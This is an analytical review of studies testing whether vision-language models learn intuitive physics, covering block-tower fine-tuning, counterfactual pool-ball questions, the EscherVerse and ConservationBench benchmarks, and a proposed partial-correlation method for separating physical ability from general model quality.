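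One version of ACRE is a small test of carry-over, with different numbers of lit machines in training and testing. Aloe scored 93.9% overall on that version, and a neuro-symbolic system scored 67.4%. But the neuro-symbolic system did better on questions that required combining evidence from several pictures, with 88.4% to Aloe's 71.2%.

Other evidence is less favourable. Melnik and colleagues report that a modified Aloe fell close to chance on CRIPP-VQA, a benchmark of colliding objects with hidden properties, when the test videos differed in kind from the training videos. Mao and colleagues found no significant difference in final scores on CLEVRER-Humans between networks first trained on CLEVRER and networks trained from scratch. The scenes were familiar to the first group, but in CLEVRER-Humans people had supplied the causal labels and described events in a much richer vocabulary. CLEVRER's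 definition of a cause may therefore explain the lack of benefit as much as a poor understanding of collisions does.

### Fine-tuning on block towers

More recent studies fine-tune a general vision-language model (train it further) on one physical task and test it on another. *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses two tasks with pictures of simulated blocks. In the first, the model judges whether a tower will fall. In the second, it sees a pyramid and judges whether any blocks would fall if the red one were not there. The second task relies on the skill tested in the first, since the model has to judge whether the remaining blocks are stable.

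Before fine-tuning, the models scored at about chance. After training on 10,000 pictures of towers with two to four blocks, they correctly judged 68% to 83% of new towers of those sizes and did better than the original models on taller ones. On photographs of real wooden towers, the larger model beat chance only for towers of four blocks. No model trained on one task did well on the other. A model trained on a mixture of the two did well on both, so limited model size does not explain the failure to transfer.

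Another version of the model was trained on people's judgments instead of the correct answers. Those judgments were right only 63.5% of the time, yet this version did better on the photographs than the one trained on correct answers. One possible reason is that people don't notice the tiny regularities in simulated pictures, so a model trained on their judgments is less likely to rely on those regularities.

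The same group then tested whether trial and error would help, as it seems to help children who play with blocks. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) had some models propose moves and rewarded them for stable towers, while others studied examples of the best moves. Models trained either way to centre a misplaced top block scored almost exactly the maximum of 20 points. Both kinds of model scored slightly below zero when the block lay on the floor beside the tower and they had to move it farther sideways.

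Some knowledge did carry over. The model that had learned by trial and error to centre the top block also judged stability fairly well, scoring 0.79 out of 1 in the results table (the text gives 0.62). An older model with the same training learned to judge stability in fewer steps than one without it, which suggests that the earlier training had taught it something relevant.

Other failures came from the form of the answer. One model had learned to give two numbers, for sideways and upward movement, and often still gave two when the task required one. It averaged 5.4 points, or 12.8 when Schulze Buschoff and colleagues counted only answers in the correct form. The counterpart that learned from examples scored 19.3. Answering in the wrong form could fairly be called a performance error, but that doesn't explain the failures of the models that gave a single number of the wrong size.

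Most of these models had eight billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers adjusted only small added components. The studies are good evidence that narrow training produces narrow skills, but much weaker evidence about models like GPT-6, which learn from far more varied material.

### Counterfactual answers without the facts

*CausalPool* (Cui, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to answer counterfactual questions also learns to describe what actually happened. The idea is that working out how a shot would have gone at twice the speed requires first seeing the shot. Cui trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 16,384 simulated clips, each showing a single ball on a pool table.

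| Training questions | Counterfactual (%) | Descriptive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 38 |
| Descriptive only | 38 | 84 |
| Counterfactual only | 70 | 45 |

Random guessing scores 25%. Training on counterfactual questions raised the descriptive score by only seven points, and the model sometimes reported a collision with the wall that never happened. Cui calls the model a "blind simulator" that answers from the wording of the question without using the video.

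The scores also fit another explanation. The starting position and speed of a single simulated ball determine its whole path, so a model can work out a different shot by reading the starting state and applying the change, ignoring whether the original ball later hit a wall. Such a model would use the video but still describe it badly. Testing the model without the clips would distinguish the two explanations. If it still scored close to 70%, it had not been using the video; if it fell to about 25%, it had been using at least the start of the shot.

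### Training on intent or on dynamics

EscherVerse, the benchmark from *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, has 8,000 questions about real videos, some about how objects move and change and others about how people's goals affect where things end up. Its designers trained Qwen3-VL-4B on three sets of 1,409 examples, matched for question format and answer distribution, and tested each version on 486 questions of each kind.

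| Training set | Intent test (%) | Dynamics test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 37.7 |
| Intent | 57.5 | 39.1 |
| Dynamics | 54.5 | 43.6 |
| Random mixture | 52.2 | 41.8 |

Each kind of training helped most on its own test. Intent training raised scores by 5.9 points more on the intent test than on the dynamics test, while dynamics training raised them by 1.7 points more on the dynamics test than on the intent test. The combined contrast is 7.5 points (uncertainty interval 3.1 to 12.2). If training had only taught the model the answer format, both kinds should have improved scores equally on both tests.

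Dynamics training added 4.3 points on the intent test, more than the random mixture did, but intent training added only 1.4 points, or about seven questions, on the dynamics test. Knowing how things move may help a model work out what someone is trying to do. But each figure averages only two training runs, and the two intent-trained models' scores on the intent test differed by about five points or more, so the difference between the two gains could be chance.

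Training on simulated scenes did not help much with the real videos in EscherVerse. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on simulations scored 45.1%, compared with 46.3% for an ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B and 49.9% for a model trained on EscherVerse's own 35,963 training questions. Even the highest-scoring of these models was far below people, who averaged 90.6%.

### Two halves of one test that disagree

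Scores can fail to carry over even within a benchmark. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConservationBench, which uses a classic task from the psychologist Jean Piaget. In some videos, someone pours liquid from a tall glass into a wide one, and the model must judge whether the amount has changed. Others show someone spreading out a row of coins, moving a straw or flattening playdough. Each of the 192 videos has a matched control in which the quantity does change, for example because some of the liquid stays in the first glass. Every question has three answer options.

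The table shows results for a few of the 112 models, none of which is among the leading models of late 2026.

| Test taker | Quantity unchanged (%) | Quantity changed (%) | Average (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 43.9 | 69.1 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 | 45.4 | 60.4 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 35.8 | 63.7 | 33.1 |
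| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 61.4 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 20.2 |
| InternVL3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4 | 2.5 | 49.4 | 1.6 |

Both halves are supposed to require the same ability, yet models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other (r = −0.51), probably because models differ in how readily they answer "the same". A model that always gave this answer would get 100% on one half, 0% on the other and 50% on average. The tiny InternVL model nearly does this and ranks 20th of 112 by average score, ahead of a Qwen model that got both videos right 12 times as often.

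Luo and colleagues set chance on pairs at 33.3%, so they count only three models as better than chance. But random guessing would get both answers right in only one pair in nine, or 11%. At least 20 of the 112 models beat that, while 82 scored below 10%. The researchers also tested Cosmos Reason, which had extra training on physical common sense and on reasoning for robots, and found the same pattern of errors.

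### Why agreement between tests is ambiguous

ConservationBench scores correlate "substantially" with scores on nine other benchmarks, which Luo and colleagues interpret as evidence of a general factor of physical understanding. But only one of the nine, PhysBench, is mainly about physics. The others include MMStar, RealWorldQA and Video-MME, which test general understanding of images or video. If ConservationBench measures physical understanding, its scores should correlate more strongly with PhysBench scores than with the others. If the correlations are all about equal, the shared factor is more likely to be the models' general quality.

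Model size alone can't be that factor, because the number of parameters explained only 2% of the variation in scores when the quantity stayed the same and 24% when it changed. But newer models are often better than older ones of the same size, so general quality could still account for the agreement.

EscherVerse used principal component analysis to find the weighted average of six category scores that best captures the differences between 27 models. This single component explained 96.56% of the variance. It would have explained all of it if the models had differed only in overall level, with the same relative strengths and weaknesses.

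Part of that figure comes from three weak models that scored between 11% and 16% overall, while all the others scored at least 38%. The three got almost no true-or-false questions right, although guessing would get about half. They probably failed to answer in the required form, which lowered their scores in every category. Without them, the published scores give a first component of about 87%. The designers checked that their result was stable when they left out any one model, but that check doesn't show the combined effect of the three weak models.

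Even 87% is high, and at least three explanations fit it:

- **A shared physical ability.** Models that understand how objects move do better in every category.
- **General quality.** Better models follow instructions, read questions and rule out bad options more reliably, whatever the subject.
- **Better eyesight.** Models that recognise objects and events more accurately make fewer mistakes on any question about a video.

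The six categories also share the same videos, question writers and formats, so scores on them would tend to agree even if the categories tested distinct abilities.

EscherVerse paired 200 questions with simpler ones that tested whether a model could see what it needed in the same frames to answer the original. Six of seven models got 70.5% to 86.0% of the simpler questions right, at least 32 percentage points more than they scored on the originals. Seeing the relevant object or event was therefore seldom enough to answer the original question. But this doesn't show why one model beats another, because the models that perceive best might still score best on the originals.

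### A discriminant test

To separate the explanations, researchers could check whether physics tests still agree once they have allowed for everything else. A partial correlation does this. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between two physics tests, and *r*₁ɢ and *r*₂ɢ are their correlations with a test of general quality, the correlation that remains is

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁ɢ*r*₂ɢ) / √((1 − *r*₁ɢ²)(1 − *r*₂ɢ²)).

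Suppose two physics tests each correlate at 0.8 with a third test that has no physics in it. If the physics tests correlate at 0.7 with each other, their correlation after controlling for the third test is only 0.17, and general quality explains most of their agreement. If they correlate at 0.9, the controlled correlation is 0.72, and they must share something else.

A good version of the study would give the same large group of models four kinds of test:

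1. CLEVRER's counterfactual questions.
2. Counterfactual questions from another group's benchmark, with different scenes and a different answer format.
3. Questions about what is visible in the same clips, such as which objects touch.
4. Equally difficult reasoning questions about something other than physics, in the same formats.

If the first two tests measure a shared physical ability, their scores should still agree after adjusting for the last two. Adjusting for the third test should remove the agreement if it comes from visual perception, and adjusting for the fourth should remove it if it comes from general model quality.

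The study would need many models, because with only 27, a remaining correlation of 0.17 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. Versions of the same model also provide less evidence than independent models, and six of the 27 in the EscherVerse analysis are fine-tuned variants.

Kearns developed a more elaborate method for text benchmarks. In his statistical model, an AI model's size predicts a set of abilities, which in turn predict benchmark scores with some measurement error. With this method, the single dominant factor, which had mostly reflected size, disappeared. The remaining abilities predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method did.

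Training experiments can give stronger evidence than correlations because researchers change one thing and measure the effect. They could train a model on physical scenes from one benchmark, then compare its gains on a second physics benchmark with its gains on the eyesight and general reasoning tests. A comparison model would get the same amount of training on other videos. If the physics training raised the second physics score much more than the other scores, and the comparison training did not, the two physics benchmarks would measure something in common beyond general model quality. The block-tower studies suggest that small models would fail this test after narrow training. Nobody appears to have tried it with varied training and one of the strongest current models.
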